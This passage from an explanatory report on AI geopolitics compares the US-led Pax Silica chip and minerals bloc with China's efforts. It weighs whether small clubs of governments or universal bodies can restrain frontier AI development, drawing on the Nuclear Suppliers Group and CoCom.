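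Such a bloc could deepen the race. A country that expects its rivals to cut it off has more reason to build its own chips, and a secure supply of minerals, chips and electricity helps the bloc's leading member build faster. Both effects are plausible, but the order of events does not suggest that each side was simply reacting to the other. China proposed its organisation five months before Pax Silica began, and set up its large chip fund in 2014.

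The blocs are also less separate than they appear in the comparison. The Standard notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both. Days after Australia and Singapore signed the declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister promoted practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Pax Silica's members also still rely on China because it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%.

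### Small clubs and universal bodies

Supporters of small groups reply that a few governments can set terms that others later accept. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, argues that the countries behind the San Francisco Declaration and a separate Paris declaration on protecting children from untested AI should turn their commitments into rules and meaningful oversight, and that other countries should eventually do the same. Trager's proposed standards body would grow in a similar way, with countries joining to gain access to trade.

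A small group of governments can usually agree on stricter limits than a large one. Suppose five governments would accept cuts of at most 50%, 40%, 30%, 10% and 0% in the size of their largest training runs. The first three could agree on a 30% cut, but all five together could not agree on any cut. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states often reach deeper cooperation if they start with a few committed members and admit others as they become ready to accept the rules.

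In AI, though, it matters a great deal which governments start. The Korea Times estimates that the United States and China together have 90% of the world's AI computing power. A club that included neither country would cover at most a tenth of it, however strict its rules. The UN includes both but cannot make either accept a limit. The smallest club that could directly slow frontier AI is therefore the United States and China, whose new dialogue so far has no rules about development.

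Earlier groups of technology suppliers suggest that it also matters whether the rival is a member. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven suppliers of nuclear technology met in London and agreed on export rules. They included the Soviet Union, although it was the main rival of most of the others. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

In 1949 the United States and its allies had set up a different kind of club, CoCom, to control exports of advanced technology to communist countries. It made Western computers and machine tools harder for the Soviet Union to buy, but it was a means of competition and did not commit either side to restraint. Its members closed it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Pax Silica looks more like CoCom than like the nuclear suppliers' group, because it organises supply among friendly countries and is not known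 to have offered China any terms for joining.
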